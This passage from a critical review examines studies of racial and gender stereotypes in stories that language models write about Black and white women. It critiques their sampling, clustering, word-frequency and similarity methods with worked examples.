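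All but one of the passages quoted from English stories come from GPT-4o, while the Portuguese ones come from Sabiá, GPT-4 and Llama. So if Black heroines have wise grandmothers in the English stories and face open racism in the Portuguese ones, the cause could be either the language or the model.

### Two small studies from 2024

In an earlier study, *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, Serene Lim and María Pérez-Ortiz tested GPT-4 through ChatGPT, repeating each test ten times. In GPT-4's stories, heroines such as Rebecca tended to have mentors and helpers, whereas heroes such as John solved problems alone. Stories about a young Chinese girl featured exotic themes of dynasties, dragons and traditional paintings. The study offers less evidence about Black heroines than its title suggests. "Rhythmic" and "soulful" come from a separate test in which GPT-4 listed ten words to describe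 a person, and the only racial description the study illustrates with stories is "Chinese".

How independent a white heroine looks may depend on whom she is compared with. Rebecca seems dependent on other people compared with John, while the white heroines in the Brazilian study seem independent compared with Amara and Amina. Bonil and colleagues have no stories about men, so they can't check this.

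The other study comes from the same university as the Brazilian team. In *"Ser ou não ser" digno de uma história de amor* ("'To be or not to be' worthy of a love story"), Corazza, Silva and Neves (2024) repeatedly asked the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for a love story. Unless they specified otherwise, they got a romance between a man and a woman whom they took to be white. When they asked what colour one heroine, Alex, was, ChatGPT replied that this was up to the writer. When they then asked it to describe Alex as a beautiful and rich young woman, it gave her fair skin with a hint of peach, eyes between green and blue, and a slender body.

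Next they told ChatGPT that Alex was Black. It apologised for the lack of diversity and described her again. Alex was still beautiful, rich and elegant, but now ChatGPT described her hair as "a majestic crown" that showed her empowerment, gave her a curvy figure, and dressed her in clothes that celebrated her heritage. It also called her presence "inspiring". Corazza and colleagues see the curves and bold colours as a sign that the model was treating Black women as exotic and sexual.

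This comparison is useful because Alex's wealth and beauty stay the same while her race changes. It suggests that an older model also associated Black heroines with heritage and inspiration, even when the heroine had money and no hardship to overcome. However, it is a single conversation, and ChatGPT wrote the second description after being corrected, so it may have stressed Alex's heritage to make up for its mistake. Something similar seems to have happened when the researchers asked for an "intersectional" love story. They got a romance between a biracial artist and a wheelchair user, with a multicultural festival in the plot, and found the couple so artificial that they gave up before the end.

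### How much 82 stories can support

The most obvious weakness of the Brazilian study is its small sample. Seven models, two languages and two races make 28 combinations, with an average of fewer than three stories each. Llama's 14 stories average fewer than two per combination. Almost half of all the stories come from OpenAI's models, so habits peculiar to those models influence the results more.

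The number of models is uncertain. The paper's list of versions has seven entries, but two of them are GPT-4o, used once in the ordinary chat window and once in Canvas, a mode that opens a separate window for editing. The introduction also gives a total of seven, but it counts three versions of Sabiá and two of ChatGPT. The introduction may be right, because one story attributed to Sabiá-3 dates from August 2024 and the only Sabiá-3 version on the list is from December. The discrepancy doesn't change what the stories contain, but it would make the study harder to repeat.

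The paper doesn't give the number of stories that contain each theme, or even the number with Black heroines. It uses only phrases such as "almost all", "most" and "as a rule". This is a more serious problem than the small sample, and the team could have fixed it in an afternoon. A sample of 82 stories can still reveal a large difference. In a hypothetical case where ancestry appeared in 35 of 41 stories about Black women but only 5 of 41 about white women, chance alone would produce so wide a gap far less than once in a million attempts.

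The study also relies heavily on one main analyst, and the colleagues who checked the readings already knew the proposed interpretation. A stronger check would have been to remove the names and any mention of race from the passages, then ask several people to independently assign each passage to a theme. High agreement would show that the themes are in the stories and not only in the analyst's expectations. Stating in advance what the reader is looking for would also help. In their close reading of chatbot stories, McKenna and Tshuma asked of every story who gets plans and a future in institutions and who gets feelings and duties to a community. A second reader could apply that question to Eliza and Amina without knowing anything about Pêcheux.

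### The dispute over validity

Bonil and colleagues anticipate such criticism and reject much of it. They describe their findings as interpretations of a particular set of stories, not as universal claims, and argue that counting would miss how a bias works in language. They say their findings should instead be plausible and coherent, a standard they base on a well-known article, Maxwell's (1992) *Understanding and Validity in Qualitative Research*. Maxwell distinguished five kinds of validity: descriptive, interpretive, theoretical, evaluative and generalizability. The team also takes from Maxwell the idea that validity belongs to the conclusions a researcher draws, not to the method.

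They are right that counting could not have produced the comparison between the two grandmothers. A program searching for the word "grandmother" would have found it in each story and reported no difference. It would also be unreasonable to dismiss a reading because another critic prefers a different one, since literary scholars often disagree about novels.

But the defence covers only some of the paper's claims. The claim that Amara's grandmother is a source of strength is an interpretation, which readers can judge from the passage. The claim that ancestry appears in almost all the stories about Black women is a description, and a coherent analysis doesn't make it accurate. The claim that language models in general confine Black women to such stories is a generalization. Maxwell's list includes description and generalizability as well as interpretation, so it gives no reason to excuse the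 last two claims from the usual checks.

Maxwell's approach is also difficult to apply to a machine. Bonil and colleagues explain that interpretations should rest on the participants' intentions and meanings. An interviewer can ask people whether an account matches what they meant, but the team insists that a language model has no intentions, so this check isn't possible. Readers would be the natural substitute, since the team holds that the text acquires its meaning when someone reads it, but the only readers in the study are the researchers.

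Their other argument against replication draws on Grieve (2021), who argued in *Observation, experimentation, and replication in linguistics* that linguists should expect many experiments to fail when others repeat them, because language depends on social context, which is never quite the same twice. This is a sensible point about experiments on people, but it applies less well to a language model, which can receive the same prompt a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts. Companies do change the models behind their chat pages, so the exact stories of 2024 may be impossible to produce again. With an openly available model such as Llama 3, though, anyone can keep a copy, run the prompt again and count how often a detail appears, such as a heroine's grandmother.

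## Sorting 2,100 stories by computer, then reading a sample

The Brazilian group's next study, *Clustering Discourses*, appeared in the proceedings of a Brazilian conference on language technology in September 2025. Bonil, Gondim and colleagues had Llama 3.2, an openly available model from Meta, write 2,100 short stories in Portuguese, up from 82 stories in the earlier study. That was too many to read closely, so the team used a computer to group similar stories and then read six from each group.

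### Producing the stories

The prompts again asked for a short story about "a Black woman" or "a white woman" (*uma mulher negra* or *uma mulher branca*). The team ran this prompt 525 times for each race, for a total of 1,050 stories. They generated another 1,050 by adding a name to the prompt. They took the most popular name in each of 105 countries from a public list derived from leaked Facebook data, and used each name in five prompts about a Black woman and five about a white woman.

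Supplying the names was an improvement on the earlier study, in which the models chose them. In this half of the stories, the same names appear with both races, so the names can't explain a difference between the stories about Black women and those about white women.

However, the team analysed the named and unnamed stories together. Separate results would show whether the racial contrast shrinks when the model no longer chooses the name. A large drop would suggest that the word "Black" affects the plot partly by leading the model to choose an African name. The team leaves the influence of names to future work and suspects that names also introduce a bias about nationality.

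### Turning stories into points

To compare stories by computer, the team used a multilingual program called BGE-M3 to convert each one into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text. The numbers work like map coordinates, but in a space with 1,024 dimensions instead of two. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together. A story about a lawyer who takes up painting should be near one about an accountant who takes up pottery, and far from one about a sorceress.

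The team then checked whether the embeddings represented the stories well. They trained a support vector machine, a program that finds the boundary that best separates two sets of points, to tell stories about Black women from stories about white women. They tried three types of boundary, each with five settings for how heavily to penalise mistakes. For each of these 15 versions, they split the stories into five parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other four, making 75 training runs in total.

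The classifiers were right 94.89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The most flexible type of boundary classified every story correctly at three of its five settings. Bonil and colleagues conclude that the embeddings represent the stories well and that the two groups are easy to tell apart.

### The classifier may only have detected the word "Black"

A simpler explanation for this accuracy is that the stories mention the woman's race. The prompt contains the word *negra* or *branca*, and a model often repeats the words of its prompt. In the story of the Black Queen, *negra* is part of the heroine's title. The team found that "Black woman" and "skin" were frequent in the stories about Black women. They do not report removing such words before making the embeddings, so a classifier could have scored highly even if the plots had been identical.

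For the same reason, passing the test is only weak evidence that the embeddings are good, because embeddings that captured the racial words and almost nothing else about the stories would also have passed.

Cheng and colleagues took this precaution in their 2023 study of self-descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, removing pronouns and every explicit reference to gender, race or ethnicity before training their classifiers. The classifiers still reached 96 per cent accuracy on GPT-4's texts and 92 per cent on GPT-3.5's, which suggests that the models' descriptions of different groups differ in more than these words.

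These figures aren't directly comparable with the Brazilian ones. Cheng and colleagues tested each of 15 combinations of race and gender against all the others. If they counted every yes-or-no decision equally, a program that labelled every text "not a Black woman" would be right 93 per cent of the time. Their texts were also descriptions of a person, in which a word like "braids" can reveal the group even when the word "Black" is removed.

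The team could apply the same control to the Brazilian stories by deleting *negra*, *branca* and related words, making new embeddings and running the classifier again. If accuracy stayed near 95 per cent, other differences between the stories would have to explain it. The team has published its code, so other researchers could also run this test.

### How the computer grouped the stories

The team sorted the stories with DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points only by how close they are. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't need anyone to label the stories by group first. It treats each dense patch of points as a cluster, whatever its shape, and leaves isolated points out of every cluster.

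DBSCAN needs two settings, a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. A story with at least that many neighbours within that distance is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with any other stories within that distance of a core point. The remaining stories are outliers. The user doesn't choose the number of clusters, but the settings affect it. If the distance is large enough, all the stories merge into one cluster, and if it is small enough, they are all outliers.

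To choose between methods and settings, the team used the variance ratio criterion, or VRC. It is high when clusters are compact and far apart:

VRC = (B / (k − 1)) / (W / (n − k))

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of clusters. W measures the spread within clusters. It is the sum of the squared distances between each point and the mean of its cluster. B measures the spread between clusters. For each cluster, we square the distance between its mean and the mean of all the points, multiply by the number of points in the cluster, and add up the results.

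Suppose the points are 0, 1 and 2 in one cluster and 10, 11 and 12 in another. The cluster means are 1 and 11, and the overall mean is 6. Each cluster mean is 5 away from the overall mean, so B = 3 × 25 + 3 × 25 = 150. Within each cluster, the squared distances from the mean are 1, 0 and 1, so W = 4. With n = 6 and k = 2, the VRC is (150 / 1) / (4 / 4) = 150. If we wrongly put the 10 in the first cluster, the VRC falls to about 5.7.

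The team's best result was a VRC of 114.41, which can't be compared with the six points' 150 to judge how neatly the stories separate. The VRC depends on the number of points as well as on how well they separate, so it is only useful for comparing groupings of the same data. If each of the six points appeared ten times, the clusters would be exactly as distinct, but the VRC would rise from 150 to 2,175.

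A fairer comparison is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters, or B / (B + W). In the example it is 97 per cent. If the team counted the outliers as a fourth group, a VRC of 114.41 for 2,100 stories implies a share of about 14 per cent, so most of the variation is among stories in the same cluster. This isn't necessarily a poor result, because embeddings also vary with names, places and phrasing.

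### Three kinds of story

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN found three clusters of stories, which divided sharply by race although the algorithm had no racial labels. The team describes the clusters as stories of social overcoming, ancestral myth and self-realisation.

| Cluster | About Black women | About white women | Stories read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social overcoming | 98% | 2% | 6 |
| Ancestral myth | 100% | 0% | 6 |
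| Self-realisation | 2% | 98% | 6 |
| Outliers | 53% | 47% | 0 |

In the stories of social overcoming, the heroine faces poverty, racism or sex discrimination and becomes a doctor, a teacher or a community leader through her own effort. One heroine, Aisha, becomes "a respected and beloved figure in her community" and proves that one person can make a difference. The model rarely wrote this plot for white women, but the few white heroines in this cluster also overcome social obstacles.

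The myths are about queens, healers, priestesses and warriors, who often inherit their knowledge from older women. They save their communities through rituals and pacts with supernatural beings. Bonil and colleagues connect these stories to ancestry and to the religions of the African diaspora, but the passage they quote as an example, about the Black Queen, contains neither. It describes a sorceress who controls the weather and defends an invented city called Azura, and could come from almost any fantasy novel. Readers have to trust the team that the other myths are closer to African traditions.

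In the stories of self-realisation, the heroine feels that something is missing. In one example, Sophia has a stable career and a quiet life but dreams of seeing the world beyond her small community. In the team's other example, a heroine also named Sophia finds "a new purpose: to share her art with the world". The heroines travel, fall in love or discover a gift, and end up reconciled with themselves.

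The racial words in the text could have helped separate Black women's stories from white women's here too, since the clustering used the same embeddings as the classifier. But they can't explain why the stories about Black women split into hardship and magic, because the model wrote both kinds in response to *negra*. The words also didn't create the plots the team found by reading the stories.

### The contrast in adjectives

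The team also made word clouds, which show more frequent words in larger type, from all the stories about each race. The adjectives they picked out for Black women include "strong", "wise", "magical", "mysterious", "capable" and "independent". For white women they list "new", "different", "special", "fascinated", "anxious", "uncomfortable", "sad" and "hesitant".

The lists overlap more than the English translation suggests, because it translates the same Portuguese word, *corajosa*, as "courageous" for Black women and "brave" for white women. "Determined" is also on both lists, and "powerful" is only on the list for white women. So the model did not use words for courage or power only for Black heroines.

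The clearest difference is in words for unhappy feelings. The white women's list includes "anxious", "sad", "uncomfortable" and "hesitant", while the Black women's list has no equivalent. This fits the complaint that the "strong Black woman" is never simply tired, and it may be the study's best evidence for it, because the word clouds cover all 2,100 stories. The team didn't give the word counts, which would have been better evidence, because a word cloud shows only roughly how much more common one word is than another. It also doesn't show whether "sad" describes the heroine or her mother, or whether the story says the heroine is "never sad".

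### Who gets the wider range of stories

Bonil and colleagues conclude that the white heroines have a broader range of experiences, while the Black heroines are confined to resilience. Their own clusters do not fit this conclusion well. The stories about Black women form two clusters, one of realistic fiction and one of legend, while nearly all the clustered stories about white women belong to a single group. The stories about Aisha and the Black Queen also differ more from each other than the stories about the two Sophias do.

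The number of clusters isn't a reliable measure of variety either, since one large, loose cluster may be more varied than two tight ones. The team could have compared the average distance between stories about Black women with the average distance between stories about white women. They calculated distances of this kind to choose which stories to read, but don't report them.

A narrower version of their argument can survive this objection. Healing a village by magic and healing it as a doctor are different plots, but in both the heroine exists to serve other people. On this account, the model seldom wrote about Black women who had a comfortable life and a problem of their own. To test this, someone would need to count how many of the 1,050 stories about Black women give the heroine both.

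### Stories outside the clusters

Such exceptions are most likely to be among the outliers, which divide almost evenly by race, but the team read none of them. The team also doesn't state how many outliers there are, which makes the other percentages hard to interpret. For example, 98 per cent of the stories in the overcoming cluster are about Black women, but the share of stories about Black women that are about overcoming may be lower.

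The published percentages are consistent with either 100 outliers, which would put nearly every story in a cluster, or 1,800, which would leave only 300 stories in clusters. With 1,800 outliers, about nine in ten stories about Black women would fall outside all three clusters. The true number is probably less extreme, but without it readers can't tell how regularly the model tied each plot to a race.

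The team chose its 18 stories by a sensible rule. From each cluster, they took the three stories with the smallest average distance to the rest and the three with the largest. They therefore read both typical and unusual examples, and nobody could pick the stories that best suited the theory. Three analysts discussed and agreed on the readings, whereas the earlier study had relied mainly on one analyst.

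Even so, six stories is a small sample. If only 60 per cent of a cluster's stories shared a plot, six drawn at random would still all share it about one time in 20. The team doesn't say how many of its six stories shared a plot, or whether the passages it quotes come from typical stories.

### No stories about "a woman"

The study has no stories from the prompt "Write a short story about a woman", so it can show that stories about Black and white women differ, but not which racial word causes the difference. If "a woman" also produced characters named Sophia, the model would be treating white women as the default, and the word "Black" would be changing the plot. If it produced a mixture of teachers, queens and painters, both words would be narrowing the range. The word "white" could plausibly do this because it is an unusual detail that a model may take as a cue.

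Some evidence from image research supports the idea of a white default. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) indicated race with pictures instead of words. They made sets of four near-identical pictures showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in the same situation, and gave them to four models that can write about images. For ten of these sets, they asked for descriptions, stories and character backstories. The models often called the Black characters "Black" or "African-American" but did not call the white ones "white" or "Caucasian".

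The plots also resembled the Brazilian ones. Words such as "overcome" and "low-income" were typical of the texts about Black characters. For a picture of a woman in an orange prison jumpsuit, one model's distinctive words included "strength", "resilience" and "journey" when the woman was Black, and "industrial", "worker" and "project" when she was white. The association between Black women and resilience can therefore appear even when the prompt contains no racial word. However, "journey" was one of the typical words for white women in the Brazilian study, which suggests that single words are poor guides to a plot. The pictures were an odd basis for fiction, because Fraser and Kiritchenko had chosen these ten situations to look possibly criminal.

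*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of image generators, points to the same conclusion. Neutrally worded prompts for women produced the lightest skin tones, though the comparison was exploratory and used pictures, not prose. The missing condition, a prompt that names no race, is simple to include. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), another image study, which tests for sexualised images, includes the prompt "full body photo of a female person" alongside versions that add a race, an activity or both.

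### One small model

*Clustering Discourses* asks how language models in general portray women, but all its stories come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This model has three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots. Its limits show in the prose. The Black Queen can make "rain or dry", and a great threat "threatened" her city, so the abstract is generous in describing the stories as grammatically coherent.

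A stereotype found in one model may or may not appear in others. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, gave three models personas of different races and had them fill in psychological questionnaires. Asian men came out as more submissive than white men in all three models. Black men came out as more aggressive than white men in the openly available models, but racial differences in aggression varied by model. The study measured questionnaire answers, not stories.

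The hardship plot seems to extend beyond Llama. In the small study by McKenna and Tshuma, characters with Black African names often lived in or near townships, the segregated districts that apartheid created, and had money worries and families who had made sacrifices for them. These stories closely resemble the overcoming cluster. McKenna and Tshuma don't report any queens or sorceresses, but their everyday story openings were unlikely to lead to a legend, so we can't tell whether the myths are unique to Llama.

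### Whether the stories are about bodies

*Clustering Discourses* claims in its abstract that the stories contain a "colonially structured framing of the female body", but most of its evidence concerns plots and character traits. Among the frequent words the team lists, the only ones that might describe a heroine's appearance are "skin" for Black women and "eyes" and "beauty" for white women. Even these are ambiguous, since "eyes" may come from a description of someone looking at a landscape, and "beauty" may describe the landscape. The four passages the team quotes mention only two body parts, Aisha's pure heart and the hand the Black Queen uses to change the weather, and don't describe what either woman looks like.

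The team could reply that "body" has a wider meaning in their tradition. The meanings in Hashiguti's "representational memory" could include the roles that people expect a dark-skinned woman to fill, so a story that makes such a woman a healer would be about her body even if it never describes her. But then the claim about bodies only restates the claim about plots and needs no separate evidence.

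Physical description matters to the colonial part of the claim because the ranking that Lugones described was largely about bodies. Stories that repeated it should describe Black heroines as tireless or sexual and white heroines as fragile, but the published passages do neither. The word "colonially" appears only in the abstract, and the rest of the paper doesn't compare the stories with colonial texts. So the study supports a claim about racially patterned plots in one model, but it doesn't establish that the stories frame women's bodies in a colonial way.

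Older research comes closer to measuring this, because the self-descriptions that Cheng and colleagues collected contain a lot of physical detail. The words that distinguished Black women included "braids", "coily", "twists" and "crown", while white personas had words such as "pale", "blonde", "blue" and "freckles". "Curvy" and "curves" were typical of Latina women but not of Black women. In these texts, Black women stood out mainly for their hair and their strength, and the most obviously sexual descriptions were of Latina women, whom the Brazilian study doesn't include. However, a model may describe bodies differently when it writes a story with a plot instead of a self-description.

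*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) offers a way to measure such descriptions. The researchers collected 316 phrases about appearance, such as "a defined jawline", and asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender, so they couldn't compare genders directly. For 53 per cent of the phrases, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. A writer can therefore convey that a character is a woman by describing her body, without using the word "woman".

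When people were asked to supply phrases, those rated more typical of women tended to be rated less typical of men (correlation −0.61). For phrases taken from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (correlation 0.27). A ready-made list of body words used to study fiction may therefore reflect what people associate with gender rather than how novelists describe characters.

Wan and colleagues studied gender, not race, but researchers could adapt their question to ask about Black and white women. They would also need to ask about more than looks. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) cites research in which people perceived Black girls as older and more sexually experienced than white girls of the same age, and notes that this perception is linked to the "strong Black woman" stereotype. Researchers could therefore reasonably measure how old a heroine seems and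 how easily she tires or gets hurt.

Researchers could start with the 2,100 Brazilian stories. They could extract every sentence about the heroine's body, remove the racial words, and ask readers to rate how old, strong, tired, fragile and attractive she seems. If readers found the Black heroines harder to tire or hurt than white heroines with the same names, that would give the abstract's claim some direct support.

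## Counting words and measuring sameness across groups

The word clouds in *Clustering Discourses* show which words are frequent, but not whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would produce. Cheng and colleagues had published a method for checking this in *Marked Personas* (2023). Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since they tested GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and GPT-4 in May 2023, but researchers still use the statistic they used.

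They asked for personas, or short descriptions of an imagined person, using six prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five ethnic groups with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person) to make 15 groups. Each model wrote 90 descriptions per group, for a total of 2,700 across all models.

### How the method picks out a group's words

To find the words typical of Black women, Cheng and colleagues compared descriptions of Black women with two larger sets: all the descriptions of white people and all the descriptions of men. They treated "white" and "man" as the unmarked defaults. They counted a word as typical only if it was significantly more common in the descriptions of Black women than in each of the larger sets.

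The comparison uses odds, meaning the number of times a word occurs divided by the number of all the other words. If a word occurs *a* times in a text of *n* words and *b* times in a text of *m* words, then

log-odds difference = ln(a / (n − a)) − ln(b / (m − b))

z = log-odds difference / √(1/a + 1/b)

The z-score measures the difference relative to the variation we would expect by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that "strength" occurs 40 times in 2,000 words about Black women and 5 times in 2,000 words about white women. The odds are 40/1,960 and 5/1,995, so the first is about eight times the second, and the log-odds difference is about 2.1. The standard error is approximately the square root of 1/40 + 1/5, or about 0.47. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives a z-score of about 4.4, well above the usual threshold of 1.96.

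This simple version breaks down for rare words. If "regal" occurs three times in one text and never in the other, the formula divides by zero. The full method therefore adds imaginary occurrences, called a prior, to both counts, in proportion to how common the word is in the rest of the collection. Suppose it adds 1,000 words to each text, one of which is "regal". The counts become 4 and 1, and the z-score is only about 1.2, so three occurrences are not enough to show a reliable difference. If ten of the added words are "strength", that word's log-odds difference shrinks from 2.1 to 1.2, but its z-score is still 4.1.

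The threshold is fairly lenient when researchers test many words at once. If 1,000 words had no real differences between groups, roughly 25 would still pass a single test by chance, although requiring a word to pass two tests removes some of these. The calculation also treats every occurrence as separate evidence. Forty uses of "strength" get the same z-score whether they come from 40 descriptions or from five that each use the word eight times.

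### What the lists contain for Black women

The words "strength" and "beautiful" passed the test for Black women in both models, as did "resilience" in GPT-4 and "resilient" in GPT-3.5. In one GPT-3.5 description, a Black woman says she comes from "a long line of warrior women". A standard program for rating emotional tone rated none of the main words for any group as negative.

The top word on GPT-4's list for Black women is "her", which reveals a weakness in the method. "Her" is more common in descriptions of Black women than in descriptions of men. It is also more common than in descriptions of white people, because two-thirds of those are about men or nonbinary people. A word can therefore pass both tests because of gender alone or, like "African", because of race alone. "Strength" was typical of Black people of all genders taken together, so its place on the list doesn't show that the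 models linked it to Black women in particular. Comparing Black women directly with white women and with Black men would have been a better test.

Cheng and colleagues have stronger evidence for resilience. They counted the descriptions that contained "resilient" or "resilience", so repeating a word within a description did not raise the count. They found these words mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour.

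The results for ancestry are less specific to one group. GPT-4's words for Black people include "ancestors" and "heritage", but its list for Latino people also has both words, and its list for Asian people has "heritage". The words for white people include "freckles" and "sunburn". This suggests that the models associated many non-white groups with ancestry, so a theory about the portrayal of Black women needs to explain why the models portrayed other groups similarly.

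Some of the words seem to contradict stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was typical only of women, while "leader" and "powerful" were typical only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can still reinforce a stereotype, because people tend to mention a quality when they think someone might doubt it. If a hospital introduced only one of its surgeons as "fully qualified", patients might start to doubt her qualifications.

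The method also requires researchers to decide in advance which group is the default. Cheng and colleagues based their choice on research into English-language web text, which may not apply to Brazil. *When AI Describes Race*, a study of image captions that includes a new set of pictures of Brazilians, found that captioning models often treated white as the default and named other races explicitly. This suggests that the same choice of default does apply to Brazil.

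### Comparison with people's descriptions

A model's stereotypes are more worrying if they exceed those of human writers. Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea had earlier asked Black and white people in the United States to describe themselves, and then to imagine being Black or white and describe that person. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same instructions, then counted words from lists of traits that Americans associate with Black and white people, which the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau compiled.

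The models used more of these words than the human writers did, but only the ones that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic". People used a wider range. "Criminal", "lazy" and "poor" never appeared in the generated descriptions. The generated descriptions may therefore be less insulting than the human ones but more stereotyped.

However, GPT-3.5 used more of the "Black" words for white people than for Black people, because it also called white men tall and athletic. The lists also missed phrases such as the crown of hair handed down by "strong Black women". Cheng and colleagues concluded that ready-made lists were inadequate, so they selected the words statistically instead. They didn't repeat the human comparison with the new method, so it is unclear whether people would mention resilience as often as the models did.

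### The test on stories

Cheng and colleagues also generated 30 stories for each of the 15 groups. They report that words such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" defined stories about marked groups, especially women of colour, while only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" defined stories about unmarked groups. Many later writers have treated this as evidence of how models portray Black women.

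The full word lists, however, show no distinctive vocabulary of hardship in stories about Black women. "Worked", "hard" and "determined" passed the test for Latino characters, and "dreams" passed for women of all races together. The only words that passed for Black women were "her", "she", "black" and the name "Sheila", though with only 30 stories the test could easily have missed a vocabulary of hardship.

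One of the published examples follows the familiar plot. Delilah Washington, a Black executive assistant, puts up with her colleagues' prejudice and wins a promotion that usually goes to white men. In another, a white man named Jack saves up and travels the world. But Li Hua, a Chinese-born engineer, also has to prove herself constantly and draws on her heritage for motivation. Her story is much closer to Delilah's than to Jack's, so models may give this plot to women of colour more generally. None of the examples is about a white woman, who might also have had to prove herself at work.

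Other models have used cruder words. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) lists the words that distinguished Black women in text that five models wrote in response to pictures, including "busty", "sassy", "bossy", "single-parent" and "maid". These are much closer to Collins's controlling images than "resilient" is, and several describe bodies. So GPT-4's flattering tone was not typical of every model of the period.

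### Measuring how alike the texts are

A word list can show that two groups differ, but not which group gets the wider range of stories. Bonil, Gondim and colleagues claimed that white heroines get the wider range, but did not measure it. In *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) measured this variety in shorter texts. They were looking for a bias psychologists have found in people, who tend to see members of lower-status groups as more alike than members of higher-status groups.

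In one study, researchers asked ChatGPT for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies, social media profiles and funny, tragic and romantic stories. ChatGPT wrote 500 texts about each group in each format, for a total of 52,000. The researchers turned each text into an embedding, then compared every pair of texts about the same group in the same format, about 13 million pairs in all.

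The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists A and B, it is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. The similarity is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles.

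Texts about each of the three minority groups were modestly more like one another than texts about white Americans were. The gap was 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. A standard deviation measures how much the similarities vary overall. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

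Gender mattered far less than race. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and among African Americans the gap was 0.010. In this study, texts about Black women were more alike than texts about white women almost entirely because of race.

The race and overall gender results held up when Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other ways of making the embeddings. But the published margins of error are too narrow, because each text appears in 499 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The gap of 0.33 would almost certainly still be statistically significant if the calculation accounted for this, but the gap of 0.010 might not.

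Racial labels could explain part of the result, as they could for the Brazilian classifier. If ChatGPT wrote "African American" more often than "white", the repeated words would make the texts about African Americans more alike even if their plots differed, especially since the texts were only 30 words long.

### Faces instead of labels

Researchers can use pictures instead of writing a racial label in the prompt. Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, gave three models computer-generated faces and asked for 50-word stories. The faces showed 20 fictional people in two versions each, which differed in features such as skin tone and the shape of the nose and lips. Human raters had judged one version of each person to look more typically Black. Each model wrote 50 stories for each of the 40 faces, or 2,000 stories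 per model.

The table shows how much more alike the stories were, in standard deviations.

| Model | More typically Black faces, compared with less typical ones | Women, compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.044 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.15 as published, probably about 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.080 | 0.40 |

The published gender figure for GPT-4 Turbo seems to be a copying error, because the figure and its margin of error are identical to those for facial features. A more detailed analysis in the same paper implies a gender figure of about 0.23.

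In GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, more typically Black facial features made the stories about women more alike, by about 0.09 and 0.19 standard deviations respectively, but made almost no difference to the stories about men. In GPT-4 Turbo, the effect was about the same for women and men.

The gender gaps are much larger than in the earlier study by Lee and colleagues, but they come from ten fictional women and ten fictional men. If the ten women happened to look more alike than the men did, that might explain why their stories were more alike. The facial-feature result is more reliable because it comes from comparing two versions of the same person. A related study by Lee, Jeon, Montgomery and Lai, which used real photographs, found no significant effect of racially typical features. Lee and Jeon think their pictures gave them better control over other differences between faces. That is plausible,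 but one positive and one null result don't settle whether these features have an effect. Neither result shows how Black women compare with white women, since Lee and Jeon's faces were all of Black or racially ambiguous people.

Their sample stories illustrate the similarity scores. In the most similar pair (0.97), both stories are about a woman named Maya who starts a community garden in "a bustling city". In a typical pair (0.55), Maya volunteers at a shelter and paints sunsets in one story, and a woman named Mira drinks coffee with her grandmother and finds a forgotten book in the other. In the least similar pair (0.12), Marcus follows an old map to a waterfall and Raj works on an invention. All six stories are labelled as being about Black women, so either the label is wrong or GPT-4o mini misidentified some of the women as men.

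Maya's stories are repetitive, but a heroine who paints sunsets resembles the white heroines in the Brazilian studies more than the Black ones. The score measures how alike the stories are, not what they have in common. Lee and Jeon acknowledge that their measure can't show whether stereotypical topics are responsible for the similarity.

Writers sometimes confuse distinctive words with sameness. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) illustrates sameness with references to kung fu in stories about Chinese people. But if kung fu appeared in a tenth of those stories and in none about other groups, it would be a distinctive word for the group, while the other nine-tenths could be as varied as stories about other groups.

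### Newer studies of gender, country and class

Two large studies from 2026 improve on these methods, but neither tests race. In BiasedTales-ML, Ouyang and colleagues varied the child's gender and the family's nationality, religion and social class. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana and colleagues varied the child's gender, the family's country of origin and the storyteller. A Nigerian or Brazilian family may be of any race, so the results for countries don't show how models portray Black and white characters.

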